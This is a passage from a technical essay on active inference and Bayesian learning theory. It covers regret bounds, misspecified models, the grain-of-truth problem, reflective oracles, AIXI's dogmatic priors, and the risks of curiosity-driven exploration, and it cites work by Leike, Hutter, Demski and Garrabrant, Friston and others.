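| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20%, from the evidence alone | 4.00 | 1.40 | Test |
| 0.5%, from evidence and preference merged | 0.09 | 1.01 | Skip |

She skips the test because she wants to be well. Her real expected cost is still 4, since her preference doesn't affect whether she already has the disease. A weaker preference would also make her skip the test. Testing stops looking worthwhile when the probability she assigns to disease falls below 1 in 18, and a preference for health of about 1.45 nats is enough to push it that low.

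New evidence would help her less than it should. She would need a symptom about 55 times as likely in sick people as in healthy ones to bring the merged probability back to 20 per cent. By then, somebody reasoning from the evidence alone would put the probability of disease at 93 per cent.

This is wishful thinking, the same mistake the gambler made when she inferred her luck from her goal. Some real patients avoid tests for similar reasons, so a merged model might describe them well, but that description doesn't explain why the patient ought to take the test.

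Designers of practical models prevent the mistake by restricting what each part of the model can affect. Observations revise the agent's estimate of its present state and its tables for how the world works. Preferences influence which policy the agent chooses, but not what it concludes from its observations. These restrictions are the split between epistemic and instrumental reasoning, expressed in one notation. A modeller who removed them to unify the theory further would produce an agent that makes the same mistake as the patient who skips the test.

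### Intentions as beliefs about oneself

Active inference might still unify the two kinds of reasoning at a later stage. After scoring its policies, the agent gives each a probability and acts on the result, so its choice takes the form of a belief about what it will do. Some philosophers had already proposed, on other grounds, that an intention is a belief of this kind.

David Velleman holds that an intention is a self-fulfilling expectation. People want to understand what they are doing, so they tend to do what they expect of themselves. A woman who expects to walk home has a reason to walk, since doing something else would puzzle her. Kieran Setiya also treats intention as a belief about one's own action, one that motivates the action as a desire would.

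If they are right, at least one rule of practical reason might follow from rules about belief. Suppose a woman intends to fly to Lisbon and knows that she can't fly without buying a ticket. If her intention includes the belief that she will fly, consistency requires her to believe that she will buy a ticket. If believing this in the right way is the same as intending to buy one, then the requirement to take the necessary means to one's ends is a requirement to have consistent beliefs.

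Michael Bratman objects that people can intend to do something without believing that they will. A man may intend to stop at a bookshop on his way home but know that once he is on his bicycle he often forgets and rides past. A defender can answer that the intention at least makes him more confident that he will stop, and active inference can express this because it assigns probabilities to policies.

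Bratman also raises an objection that is harder to answer, which is that the woman could be mistaken about what she intends. Suppose she believes that she intends to buy the ticket, and therefore that she will buy it, but she has never formed the intention. Her beliefs are consistent with one another, but her plan lacks a necessary step. This fault is practical, and making her beliefs more consistent wouldn't correct it.

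Bratman also thinks that intentions settle questions that beliefs and desires leave open. If a traveller finds two destinations equally attractive, she can pick one arbitrarily and start planning the trip. Junker and colleagues argue that the optimistic theory can't break such a tie, because both predictions are equally precise. A planner that minimises expected free energy gives the two trips equal probability, and a program can draw one at random. Once the traveller buys a ticket to Lisbon, the purchase is evidence that she is following the Lisbon plan, so the probability of that plan rises. This reproduces some of the stability of an intention. But she can decide on Lisbon before she buys anything, and the equal probabilities don't represent that decision.

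Friston and others have suggested that an intention is a prior belief that the agent will bring about a certain hidden state. Junker and colleagues doubt that such a prior differs enough from a belief or a desire to play the role Bratman gives intentions. They leave open whether Bratman is right, since some philosophers think beliefs and desires together can explain everything intentions do.

### What a reduction would require

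A modeller can turn any utility function U over a finite set of outcomes into a preference prior by setting C(o) proportional to exp(U(o)), and can recover U, up to a constant, by taking the logarithm. This can be very useful because it lets one kind of algorithm handle both beliefs and preferences. But the translation works equally well in both directions, so it doesn't show that preferences are really beliefs, or the reverse. It also doesn't reduce instrumental rationality to epistemic rationality, because it doesn't show that an agent that met every standard for good beliefs would also meet every standard for good choices without any further rule.

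Two rats can both know the T-maze perfectly and update by Bayes' rule, while one prefers food to shocks and the other prefers shocks to food. They agree on what each arm will bring but enter different arms. No observation of the maze could show that either has the wrong preferences. Junker and colleagues quote David Lewis on this point: "Any values can go with any credences". Evolution would soon eliminate rats that seek shocks because they leave fewer descendants, even though they predict just as well.

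A more modest reduction would take the preferences as given and derive only the rule for pursuing them. Active inference appears to do this by giving the agent a prior belief that it will follow policies with low expected free energy. Suppose two rats both prefer food, but one has this prior and the other has a prior belief that it will choose its moves at random. If each acts on its prior, the random rat predicts how often it will turn left just as accurately as the other rat does, but it gets less food. Accuracy doesn't favour either prior, so the reason for giving a rat the one that leads to food has to come from its preference for food.

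## What Bayesian learning guarantees, and the grain of truth it needs

Two rats with opposite preferences can predict equally well, so good prediction doesn't determine what to do. But a Bayesian learner is guaranteed a limit, known in advance, on the total amount by which its forecasts will fall short of the best possible ones, provided its prior gives some probability to the process that really generates its observations. This condition is the grain of truth that Demski suspected predictive processing needs.

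### A limit on total surprise

Suppose a forecaster considers 1,000 hypotheses about the weather and gives each the same prior weight. Each hypothesis ν gives a probability ν(x) to any sequence x of wet and dry days. Her own probability for the sequence is the weighted average of theirs, which statisticians call a mixture:

ξ(x) = Σ w_ν ν(x)

No term in this sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one term. If μ is the true process and w is its weight, then

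ξ(x) ≥ w μ(x)

−ln ξ(x) ≤ −ln μ(x) − ln w

The left side of the second line is the forecaster's total surprise over the sequence, since her daily surprises add up to it. The term −ln μ(x) is the total surprise of someone who knew the true process from the start. The difference between them is her regret, which can never exceed −ln w. With a weight of 1/1000, her total regret is at most 6.9 nats, however many days she forecasts.

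Because her total expected regret is limited, her daily errors must shrink toward zero. Her expected regret for a single day is the divergence of her forecast from the true one, averaged over what might have happened before. It can exceed 0.01 nats on at most 690 days, because 691 such days would total more than the limit of 6.9 nats.

The limit is easier to picture when the true process involves no chance. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, counts the mistakes of a learner that always predicts the outcome it considers most probable. Whenever it is wrong, it gave the right outcome a probability of at most one half, so the probability it assigns to the true sequence falls by at least half. That probability can't fall below the weight of the true hypothesis. If that weight is 1/1000, the learner can make at most nine mistakes.

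A low prior weight adds little to the limit on regret, because the limit depends only on the weight's logarithm. A weight of one in a million raises the limit to 13.8 nats. The Solomonoff prior relies on this to give every computer program some weight, with less for longer programs. If a program of 1,000 bits has a weight of 2^−1000, the learner's regret against it is at most 693 nats. No computer can calculate this mixture exactly, so it serves as an ideal.

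The derivation did not require μ to be true. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the hypotheses as experts whom the learner trusts in proportion to their posterior probabilities, and the same limit holds against each expert, right or wrong. A learner without a grain of truth therefore still predicts nearly as well as its best hypothesis, but it has no assurance that this hypothesis is good.

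### When forecasts merge with the truth

In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a related theorem with a slightly weaker condition. If the learner never gives probability zero to an event whose true probability is positive, its forecasts of the entire future converge to the true probabilities with probability one. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* presents this as an answer to whether two people with different priors will eventually agree if they keep watching the same events.

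Predictions about the "entire future" include claims that no finite number of observations could establish, such as Leike's example that all ravens are black. If that claim is true and the learner's prior contains a grain of truth, the learner's confidence in it approaches certainty, even though the learner has only ever seen some of the ravens.

The condition also covers such claims, so it is stricter than it looks. A coin with a one-in-three chance of heads and a coin with a two-in-three chance can both produce any finite run of tosses. But in the long run the first is certain to land tails more than half the time, and the second is certain not to. Someone who is sure they are tossing the first coin therefore gives probability zero to something the second coin is certain to do. If they are in fact tossing the second, they will never learn to predict it correctly.

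Learners that count, like the rat that learned where its food was, meet the condition only in a weaker form, because they spread their prior over infinitely many possible frequencies and so give each exact frequency zero weight. Their forecasts of the next few observations still approach the true ones, but Leike notes that no learner can achieve the full merging of Blackwell and Dubins for every possible coin. Their regret also has no fixed limit. For one unknown frequency, it grows roughly as ½ ln n, where n is the number of observations, so the regret per observation approaches zero.

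### A fair coin and two false hypotheses

Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads one time in three and that it lands heads two times in three. The learner starts with even odds. Each head doubles the odds of the second hypothesis, and each tail halves them. The log-odds therefore move by ln 2, or about 0.69, at every toss, and are equally likely to go up or down.

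After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, which gives one hypothesis odds of 2^100 to 1. In about 94 per cent of cases, the learner is more than 99 per cent sure of a false hypothesis that is no closer to the truth than the one it has rejected. If the tosses continue, the balance of heads and tails will eventually reverse, and the learner will become just as sure of the other hypothesis. These reversals never stop, though the waits between them can be very long.

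A learner who is certain of either hypothesis has an expected regret of ½ ln(½ ÷ ⅔) + ½ ln(½ ÷ ⅓), or 0.059 nats per toss, relative to someone who knows that the coin is fair. The table compares three learners by their average regret against that same baseline.

| Hypotheses the learner considers | Regret after 10,000 tosses (nats) | Regret after 1,000,000 tosses (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 with equal weights, one of them a fair coin | At most 6.9 | At most 6.9 |
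| Every frequency of heads, with starting counts of 1 and 1 | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| One third and two thirds only | About 560 | About 58,600 |

Statisticians call the last case misspecification. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior ends up within a limited set of hypotheses, which may contain more than one, but needn't settle down within that set. If the model is correct, the set contains only the true value. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved for much larger models that, under conditions on the model and the prior, the posterior concentrates near the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth.

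For example, if the coin landed heads 55 per cent of the time, the divergence would be 0.029 nats for the hypothesis of two thirds and 0.099 for the hypothesis of one third. The learner would settle on two thirds and permanently overestimate the chance of heads by nearly 12 percentage points.

For perception, a worse problem is that a model can predict observations perfectly and still be wrong about their causes. If the woman at the window explains wet grass on seven mornings in ten by raising her prior for rain to 0.71, she will be 92 per cent sure of rain whenever the grass is wet. If it actually rains on three nights in ten, and a sprinkler she hasn't considered accounts for the other wet mornings, she should be only 39 per cent sure. Her forecasts of wet grass have no regret, so she will not discover the mistake by watching more mornings. Demski and Garrabrant list several things that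 can go wrong without a grain of truth, including bad estimates of hidden variables, posteriors that oscillate for ever, poorly calibrated probabilities and mistaken causal structure.

### A nearly correct model that learns badly

A misspecified learner may also take a long time to find its best hypothesis. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) give an example in which the learner's two hypotheses for a coin's probability of heads are 0.2 and 0.8, but the true probability is 0.6. The 0.8 hypothesis is better, but after 50 tosses the evidence does not favour it about one time in ten. If the true probability were 0.8, this would happen less than one time in ten thousand.

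In their main experiment, a Bayesian learner used linear regression to predict a number from up to 50 measurements, of which only four mattered. The models it compared used different numbers of measurements, but all assumed that every data point was equally noisy. In fact, each point had an even chance of being noisy or easy, and at an easy point all the measurements and the number to be predicted were exactly zero. The learner's models included the correct line, so only the assumption about noise was wrong.

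The learner came to favour models with many irrelevant measurements, even though the easy points lie exactly on the correct line and should have helped. Until it had seen 100 points, its squared error was about three times that of the best model, and its predicted errors were too small. It eventually recovered, but took much longer when it had 100 measurements to choose from. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that it would never recover with an unlimited number. When they made the noise equal everywhere, the same learner did excellently, and extra measurements did no harm.

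The limit on regret held throughout. The learner's total surprise stayed close to the best model's because its forecast averaged several models and resembled none of them. This average gave the outcomes high enough probabilities, but its central prediction was poor. A guarantee about surprise therefore doesn't carry over to squared error when the model is wrong, even though the two increase together for any single model in the set.

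Grünwald and van Ommen concede that they chose their example to cause trouble and that the effect needs further study in real data. Other standard ways of choosing a model, including cross-validation, also had severe problems with the example, so the trouble isn't unique to Bayesian inference.

They propose raising the likelihood in Bayes' rule to a power η, called the learning rate. Setting η = 1 gives the ordinary rule, and smaller values give the data less weight, down to none at η = 0. Their method, SafeBayes, tries several values of η. One version picks the value for which single models drawn from the posterior, rather than their average, would have best predicted each new point. It almost matched ordinary Bayesian inference when the model was right and did far better when the model was wrong.

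This matters for active inference because, with bell-shaped noise of a fixed size, lowering η is the same as lowering the precision of the observations. A learner with a false model can misjudge how far to trust its data as well as what the data mean, so an agent that sets its precisions by minimising free energy may not find a suitable value. Grünwald and van Ommen tried the equivalent, choosing the value that makes the data most probable, and it failed.

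### What minimising free energy inherits

An agent can treat its hypotheses as hidden states. Its free energy F for a whole sequence is then −ln ξ(x), the surprise of the mixture, plus the divergence of its belief from the posterior. An agent that always brought this divergence to zero would be equivalent to the forecaster with the 1,000 hypotheses, and its regret would have the same limit under the same condition. Minimizing F can't add a missing hypothesis, whether it is a fair coin or a sprinkler.

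Most practical agents restrict the form of their beliefs and can't reach the posterior. Suppose the woman now knows about the sprinkler. She is certain that either rain or the sprinkler wet the lawn, but not both, and finds them equally likely. To save effort, she keeps a separate belief about each and treats them as independent. If she gave each a probability of 0.5, she would give a probability of 0.25 to both having happened, which her model rules out, and F would be infinite. F is lowest when she is certain that it rained and the sprinkler was off, or the reverse. In either case, F exceeds her surprise by ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

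Her model gave the true explanation a probability of 0.5, but her approximate belief gives it either 1 or 0. If it gives 0 and she uses this belief as her new prior, no later evidence about that night can change her mind. An approximation can thus remove a grain of truth that the model contained. Milder restrictions only make an agent overconfident, but even then the limit of −ln w applies to forecasts from the exact posterior, and an agent that forecasts from approximate beliefs adds an error at each step. These errors need not shrink.

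### Optimal by some prior

Some writers on active inference argue for its generality with the complete class theorem, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s. A decision rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in some. Under technical conditions, every admissible rule is what a Bayesian would follow with some prior, or a limit of such rules. If the modeller can choose the preferences as well as the prior, nearly any behaviour can be described as optimal.

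Suppose a driver chooses the valley road every morning, and the trip always takes 35 minutes. The hill road takes 25 minutes when clear and 60 when blocked. Her choice is optimal if she thinks the probability that the hill road is blocked is above 2/7, or about 0.29. A third road that always took 40 minutes would be inadmissible, because the valley road is always faster. But the third road could still be optimal if she liked its view enough to accept the longer trip.

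If the hill road is never blocked, she gets to work ten minutes later than necessary every day. The theorem guarantees that some prior makes her choice sensible, whether or not that prior is close to the truth. Leike proves a more extreme result, that every policy is admissible for agents that might face any computable environment.

Similarly, a modeller who finds a generative model and a preference prior under which an animal minimises expected free energy has described the animal's behaviour. The description may be useful, but it gives no reason to expect the animal to succeed, because the modeller chose the model to fit the animal's behaviour and success depends on how well the model fits the world.

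### Other players

When a learner is predicting a coin or the weather, a designer can often nearly meet the condition by adding hypotheses. Other agents are harder to cover because their actions depend on what they expect the learner to do. The phrase "grain of truth" comes from this setting. In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeatedly play the same game. If each player's prior gives some probability to the strategies the others actually use, and each player acts optimally given her own beliefs, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only her own strategy.

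It is hard to find a set of strategies for which this works. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give one for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better in any one round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player thinks the other will cooperate until some round, or until somebody defects, and then defect forever. The best reply is to cooperate until the other seems likely enough to defect soon, and to defect from then on. This reply is one of the strategies the players consider, so both have a grain of truth.

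Suppose the players also consider tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move. The best reply to this larger set of strategies is no longer in the set, so each player plays a strategy to which the other assigns zero probability. Adding that strategy to the set changes the best reply again. According to Leike and colleagues, this is typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environment it reasons about.

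Demski and Garrabrant therefore distinguish two problems with assuming that the truth is among the hypotheses. In ordinary machine learning, the assumption may be unrealistic but is usually consistent, whereas it may contradict itself when other agents are involved. They compare the second case to drawing a map of an unfinished road when the builders will see the map and build the road to prove the map wrong.

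One of Leike's examples shows the contradiction precisely. For any learner that predicts a sequence of zeros and ones, there is an opponent that always produces the digit the learner finds less probable (or a one if it finds them equally probable). The learner's loss on each digit is then at least ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while somebody who knew the opponent's method would have no loss. After ten digits the learner's regret is at least 6.93 nats, which is more than a prior weight of 1/1000 on this opponent would allow. Every further digit halves the largest weight the learner can have given it, so the learner's prior, however broad, must give this opponent zero weight.

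### An oracle that can answer questions about itself

Leike and colleagues avoid the contradiction by letting the agents use randomness in a particular way. Every agent can consult a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that takes a computer program, its input and a probability p, and answers whether the program will output 1 with a probability greater than p. The program may itself consult the oracle, even about its own output.

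If the probability is above p, the oracle has to answer yes, and if it is below p, no. If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. Consider a program that asks whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0 and then does the opposite of what the oracle answers. A definite answer would always be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, which is the case in which a random answer is allowed. (The opponent in Leike's example avoids this because it never acts at random.)

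Leike and colleagues use such an oracle to construct a set of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the best replies of Bayesian agents whose priors cover the set. These agents can all assign one another nonzero probability without contradiction. No program can compute the oracle, but a program can approximate it with a series of guesses that eventually reach any desired accuracy, although nobody can tell when they have reached it.

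In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) write that the 2016 paper neither fully stated nor proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, because it concentrated on players who don't know the rules of their game and so needed a different way of choosing actions. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the 2016 paper's three authors, supply the missing proof for players who know the game they are repeating.

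This solves the logical problem, but it is far from a design for an agent. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, agents with reflective oracles still have unlimited computing power and know every consequence of their beliefs. A brain is much smaller than the world it has to predict, and that world contains other brains of the same size.

### Predicting oneself

An agent that predicts its own actions faces a similar difficulty even when it is alone. Its actions depend on its predictions, so a correct hypothesis about its behaviour has to describe the agent that holds it. Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles to construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. This agent can choose its next action by predicting what it will do afterwards, instead of planning every later step.

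Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, go further and remove the boundary between the agent and its environment. Their embedded Bayesian agents hold hypotheses about whole universes that include the agent, and predict their own actions along with their observations. These predictions converge to the truth if the prior gives some probability to the agent's actual universe, which includes the agent's own way of learning. Meulemans and colleagues, too, rely on reflective oracles to meet this condition with a prior that covers all computable universes.

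Self-prediction also changes how such agents choose, because they treat their own actions as evidence about similar agents. Suppose two copies of one program play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. An ordinary player treats the other's move as fixed and defects. An embedded agent infers that its copy will make the same move it does, so it expects to do better by cooperating. In this theory, groups of agents settle into a kind of equilibrium in which each does what is best by its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of others.

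An active inference agent's probabilities for its policies are beliefs about itself, and they need a grain of truth like any other beliefs. The standard scheme can fail to provide one. The rat in the T-maze would look at the cue and go where it pointed, but none of the fixed action sequences it considered describes that behaviour.

Sophisticated inference fixes this in a small maze. It works backwards from the last move, so no prediction has to refer to itself. But there has to be a last move, and the method doesn't help when the maze contains another agent that is predicting what the rat will do.

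### Doing without the condition

Researchers have also looked for guarantees that hold even when none of the hypotheses is true. One is the limit on regret against each expert, but it only compares the learner with its own hypotheses. Two more ambitious proposals change what a belief has to achieve or what a hypothesis is.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, treats probabilities as market prices for statements, including unproved mathematical ones. It adjusts these prices so that no trader using a reasonably fast algorithm can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. It suits a reasoner that hasn't had time to work out all the consequences of its beliefs, whereas a Bayesian is supposed to have done so already.

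Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and a collaborator began publishing in 2020, replaces each hypothesis with a set of probability distributions. The agent chooses the policy whose worst expected result across the set is best. A hypothesis can then be true without being complete. For example, it might specify that every second digit of a sequence is zero and leave the others open, even to an opponent who chooses them to defeat the agent. The agent still needs a true hypothesis of this kind, but a partial description can fit inside an agent much smaller than its world.

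## Guarantees for a learner that also acts

Suppose an agent stands in a corridor in front of door B, which it has never opened. Behind the door is either a prize, which gives a reward of 1 a day for ever, or a disaster, which gives a reward of −1 a day for ever. If the agent goes through, it can't come back. It gives the prize a probability of 1 per cent and the disaster 99 per cent, but the prize is actually behind the door.

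The agent's prior gives the true hypothesis a probability of 1 per cent, so its total regret as a forecaster can't exceed −ln 0.01, or 4.6 nats. Its actual regret is zero, because both hypotheses predict the same view of the corridor while the door stays shut. What it sees there therefore never changes the 1 per cent. The agent expects opening the door to be worth 0.01 − 0.99, or −0.98 a day, so it stays outside and never gets the prize. The limit on its regret covers only the observations that its own actions produce.

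### A prior that forbids exploring

A broader prior doesn't remove the problem. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is an idealised agent that considers every computable environment, so it has a grain of truth whenever its environment is computable. Meulemans and colleagues recount a conjecture that AIXI would therefore end up acting optimally in any such environment. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), by Jan Leike and Hutter, shows how badly this can fail.

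They start with any policy that a computer could follow, such as sitting still, and imagine an environment ν that enforces it. While the agent obeys, ν behaves exactly like AIXI's usual mixture of environments, ξ. After the first disobedient action, it gives a reward of zero for ever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. They then build a new prior:

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

Here ε is a small positive number. Every computable environment keeps some weight, so the prior still contains a grain of truth. But ν and ξ give the same probability to everything an obedient agent could observe, so the agent's belief in hell never changes.

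If the highest possible reward is 1 a day and ε is 0.01, the odds in favour of hell are 100 to 1, so the agent can't expect more than about 0.01 a day from disobeying. It will sit still as long as it expects more than that from doing so. Leike and Hutter call ξ′ a dogmatic prior because it can make AIXI conform to any arbitrary ideology.

Nobody would choose such a prior on purpose, but Leike warns that an unlucky choice can make an agent misbehave as drastically as a malicious choice. People can have a mild version of this problem. A man who is sure that oysters will make him ill never eats one, so he never finds out whether he is right.

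### How much curiosity it would take

Active inference agents also value information, which gives them a reason to open the door. Finding the prize would change the agent's beliefs a great deal, but the agent gives this only a 1% chance. Its expected information gain is −0.01 ln 0.01 − 0.99 ln 0.99, or 0.056 nats. The agent calculates this gain from its own beliefs, so the more confident it is in a mistaken belief, the less it expects to learn by testing that belief.

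If the agent plans ten days ahead, opening the door has an expected value of −9.8. It will open the door only if its designer multiplies the information term by at least 175.

| Probability it gives the prize | Expected information (nats) | Expected value over ten days | Weight on information needed to open the door |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.056 | −9.8 | 175 |
| 10% | 0.325 | −8.0 | 25 |
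| 40% | 0.673 | −2.0 | 3 |

Planning 100 days ahead would raise the weight in the first row to 1,750, because the disaster causes a loss every day but the agent learns what is behind the door only once.

An agent that gives curiosity a weight above 175 goes through the door whichever room is behind it, because it can't tell the two rooms apart from the corridor. Its 99 per cent belief that the door leads to disaster may be well founded, and if so, this much curiosity will ruin it at 99 of every 100 such doors.

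### Why no method is safe

Other ways of exploring have the same problem. If two worlds differ only in what is behind the door, a prize in one and a disaster in the other, then an agent sees the same things in both until it opens the door. Its probability p of ever opening the door is therefore the same in both. In the long run, it loses an average of 1 − p a day in the world with the prize and p a day in the world with the disaster. These losses add up to 1, so in at least one of the worlds the average is half a unit a day or more.

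| Method | Long-run daily loss if the door hides the prize | Long-run daily loss if it hides the disaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never open the door | 1 | 0 |
| Toss a coin once to decide | ½ | ½ |
| Open it out of curiosity | 0 | 1 |
| Thompson sampling | 0 | 1 |

In Thompson sampling, the agent draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then draws again. If it assigns a 1 per cent probability to the prize being behind the door, it has a 63 per cent chance of opening the door within 100 draws and is certain to open it eventually. Meulemans and colleagues note that adding this kind of exploration can alleviate AIXI's failure to become optimal.

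Leike proves that the value of Thompson sampling converges to that of the optimal policy. An agent that meets this guarantee can still ruin itself, because it is compared only with the best policy available from its present situation, and after a ruinous mistake no policy does better than any other. To show that total regret grows more slowly than time, Leike has to assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

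The agent can do better if it has a safe source of knowledge other than trial and error with the door. If the door had a keyhole, looking through it would be worth 0.01 × 10, or 0.1, over the ten days, and the agent should look if it would give up less than that by doing so. It might also learn from someone who had seen inside, or start with a prior that evolution or a designer had fitted to the dangers it faces.

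### A theorem for curious agents

Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity is Knowledge*, prove two theorems for a setting in which mistakes don't last. They describe the results as the first guarantee that an agent minimising expected free energy will both learn the truth and keep its regret within a limit. In each round, the agent chooses a query x, such as a place to put a sensor, and receives a noisy result y. It picks the query that maximises

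β I(x) − E[h(y)]

I(x) is the information the agent expects to gain, and h(y) is its nonnegative estimate of how undesirable the result is. The weight on curiosity is β. Apart from this weight, the formula is expected free energy with its sign reversed.

The first theorem concerns learning and has the following assumptions:

- The truth is one of a discrete set of hypotheses that the agent considers, and the agent's initial uncertainty, H₀, is finite.
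- For each query it chooses, the wrong hypotheses on average predict a cost higher than the true hypothesis does, by at least A.
- In every round, β is at least as large as the lowest ratio of expected cost to expected information among the available queries.

Li and colleagues state that, under these conditions, the agent can reduce the expected probability it gives to wrong hypotheses to ε by running for β̄H₀/(Aε) rounds, where β̄ is the largest β it has used.

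The third assumption ensures that the expected cost of the chosen query is at most β times the information it offers. The agent can't expect to gain more than H₀ of information in total, so its total expected cost is at most β̄H₀. In each round, the agent expects a cost of at least A times the probability it still gives to wrong hypotheses. It therefore can't keep giving them a high probability for long.

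This argument limits the average error over all the rounds, so it guarantees that the error falls to ε in some round, but not that it stays there. H₀ can also be too low a limit on the information gained when the truth looked improbable at the start. An agent that gives the truth a prior probability of 1 per cent has an initial uncertainty of only 0.056 nats. Evidence for the truth first makes the agent less certain, and it may then gain far more than 0.056 nats as it becomes certain again. H₀ limits the information only on average over the hypotheses, weighted by the prior. For a particular truth, the inequality behind the forecaster's guarantee gives a limit of H₀ divided by that truth's prior probability, which is 100 times H₀ here.

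### Regret and noise

The second theorem concerns an unknown function, such as how a plant's yield depends on its temperature setting. The agent's prior is a Gaussian process, which is a bell-curve distribution over functions, and Li and colleagues assume that it describes the function correctly. With high probability, the total regret after T rounds is at most

β̄ρ_T + L(√ζ_T + √(2/π)) √(C T ρ_T) + ΣB_t

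ρ_T is the most information that T queries could provide, and L is the maximum rate at which the true regret can change with the outcome. B_t is the largest possible gap between the agent's estimate of the cost and the true regret in round t. C depends on the noise, and ζ_T depends on the accepted probability of failure.

For many smooth functions, ρ_T grows much more slowly than T. If β̄ also stays fixed and the gaps B_t shrink to zero, the average regret per round falls to zero, although the total may keep growing. But if the agent misjudges the cost by 0.1 in every round, the limit rises by 0.1 each round.

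Noise creates a similar problem. Suppose the cost is the distance between the measured result and a target, and noise keeps the expected cost at 0.1 or more even for the best query. The agent's total expected cost over T rounds is then at least 0.1T. Since the cost of each chosen query is at most β times its information, β̄ρ_T must also be at least 0.1T. The first term of the limit therefore grows at least linearly with T, and the theorem no longer shows that average regret vanishes. By the same reasoning, the error in the first theorem cannot fall below 0.1/A.

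Both theorems also rely on every query remaining available in every round, which isn't in the list of assumptions. A bad query therefore uses up only one round and doesn't prevent the agent from trying another.

If a day in the corridor costs 1, a day with the prize 0 and a day in the disaster 2, opening door B has an expected cost of 1.98 and offers 0.056 nats of information, while staying outside offers none. The third assumption therefore requires a β of at least 35, and an agent that curious opens the door. In the theorems' setting, it would be back in the corridor the next morning. The second assumption fails if the disaster is real, because the wrong hypothesis, that there is a prize, then predicts a lower cost than the true hypothesis does. The theorem therefore covers the agent only if its fear of disaster is false.

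### What the experiments tested

Li and colleagues first tested the learning theorem in a world with six hidden states and four actions, only one of which was informative. The agent learned faster when its prior gave more weight to the truth. It failed to settle on the truth when β was too small or when the second assumption did not hold. In a search for the best point on a curve, reducing curiosity lowered regret, as long as curiosity did not fall too low.

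Another simulation used a cloud of chemical particles. The agent had to infer where the source was, which way the wind blew or which of six sources were active, and it was penalized when its sensor received too many particles. β had to be larger when the answer was harder to infer from the readings, but too large a β made the estimates worse. In a fourth experiment, the agent planned energy resources for a small simulated power network while learning what a decision-maker preferred. A constant error in its estimate of those preferences made regret grow roughly in proportion to time, as the theorem suggests.

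These results support the claim that an agent needs enough curiosity but not too much. They don't test cases outside the theorems. In the chemical experiments, the true answer was always among the agent's 400 or 64 hypotheses, and the agent lost only one reading when it overloaded a sensor. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees can weaken when the model is wrong, the world changes or part of it is hidden.

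### Shrinking a model

Proponents of active inference address a wrong model by letting the agent change the model's structure. In one method, Bayesian model reduction, the agent fits a large model and then calculates how probable its data would have been under a simpler one. It can do this from the large model's prior and posterior, without going back to the data.

Suppose an arm of a maze has given food on 6 of 10 visits. The large model allows any probability of food and starts with counts of 1 for food and 1 for no food, so it gives this sequence a probability of 1/2310. A simpler model that fixes the probability of food at one half gives it 1/1024, so the evidence favours the simpler model by 2.3 to 1. If there had been food on 9 visits, the large model would have given the sequence a probability of 1/110, and the evidence would have favoured it by 9.3 to 1.

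In *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025) use this method to make an agent look for the evidence that would best distinguish between models. The agent faces three coloured balls, sees only the one it is looking at, and has to name the correct colour. If the middle ball is green, the answer is green. If it is red, the answer is the colour of the left ball, and if it is blue, the colour of the right ball. The agent knows everything about the game except this rule.

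There are 2^432 ways to mark the game's combinations of states as correct or incorrect. The researchers reduce these to 81 candidate rules, including the true one. In each rule, the colour of one ball determines which ball has the right colour. The agent adopts a rule when the odds in favour of that rule exceed e^16, or almost nine million to one. The results are averages over 64 games.

| What the agent seeks information about | Trials needed to find the rule | Score |
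| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden states, parameters and rules | 19.4 | 150 |
| Hidden states only | 28.5 | 89 |
| Nothing | No rule found after 64 trials in about half the games | 51 |

In one game, the fully curious agent adopted a wrong rule after six trials, with odds of nine million to one in the rule's favor. If those odds were accurate, such an error should almost never happen in 64 games, so the agent's approximate odds probably exaggerate the evidence.

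The agent learns first and pursues its goal afterwards. Until it has adopted a rule, it has no preference between right and wrong answers. After that, a right answer is worth 2 nats and a wrong one −6. If it had these preferences from the start, a blind guess would have an expected value of ⅓ × 2 − ⅔ × 6, or −3.3. Being told whether the guess was right can provide at most 0.69 nats of information, so the agent would do better to say nothing. The design avoids the problem of door B by switching off the agent's preferences while it learns.

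### Growing a model from nothing

Reduction can only select special cases of the large model, so it can't find a cause that the large model lacks. For that, the model has to grow. Friston, Parr and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning*, describe an agent that adds to its model when its existing hidden states can't explain a new observation. It learned a small arcade game, in which a paddle returns a ball towards rows of targets while avoiding bombs, in three phases:

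- The agent moved the paddle at random for 10,000 frames and grouped the pixels and other signals that tended to change together.
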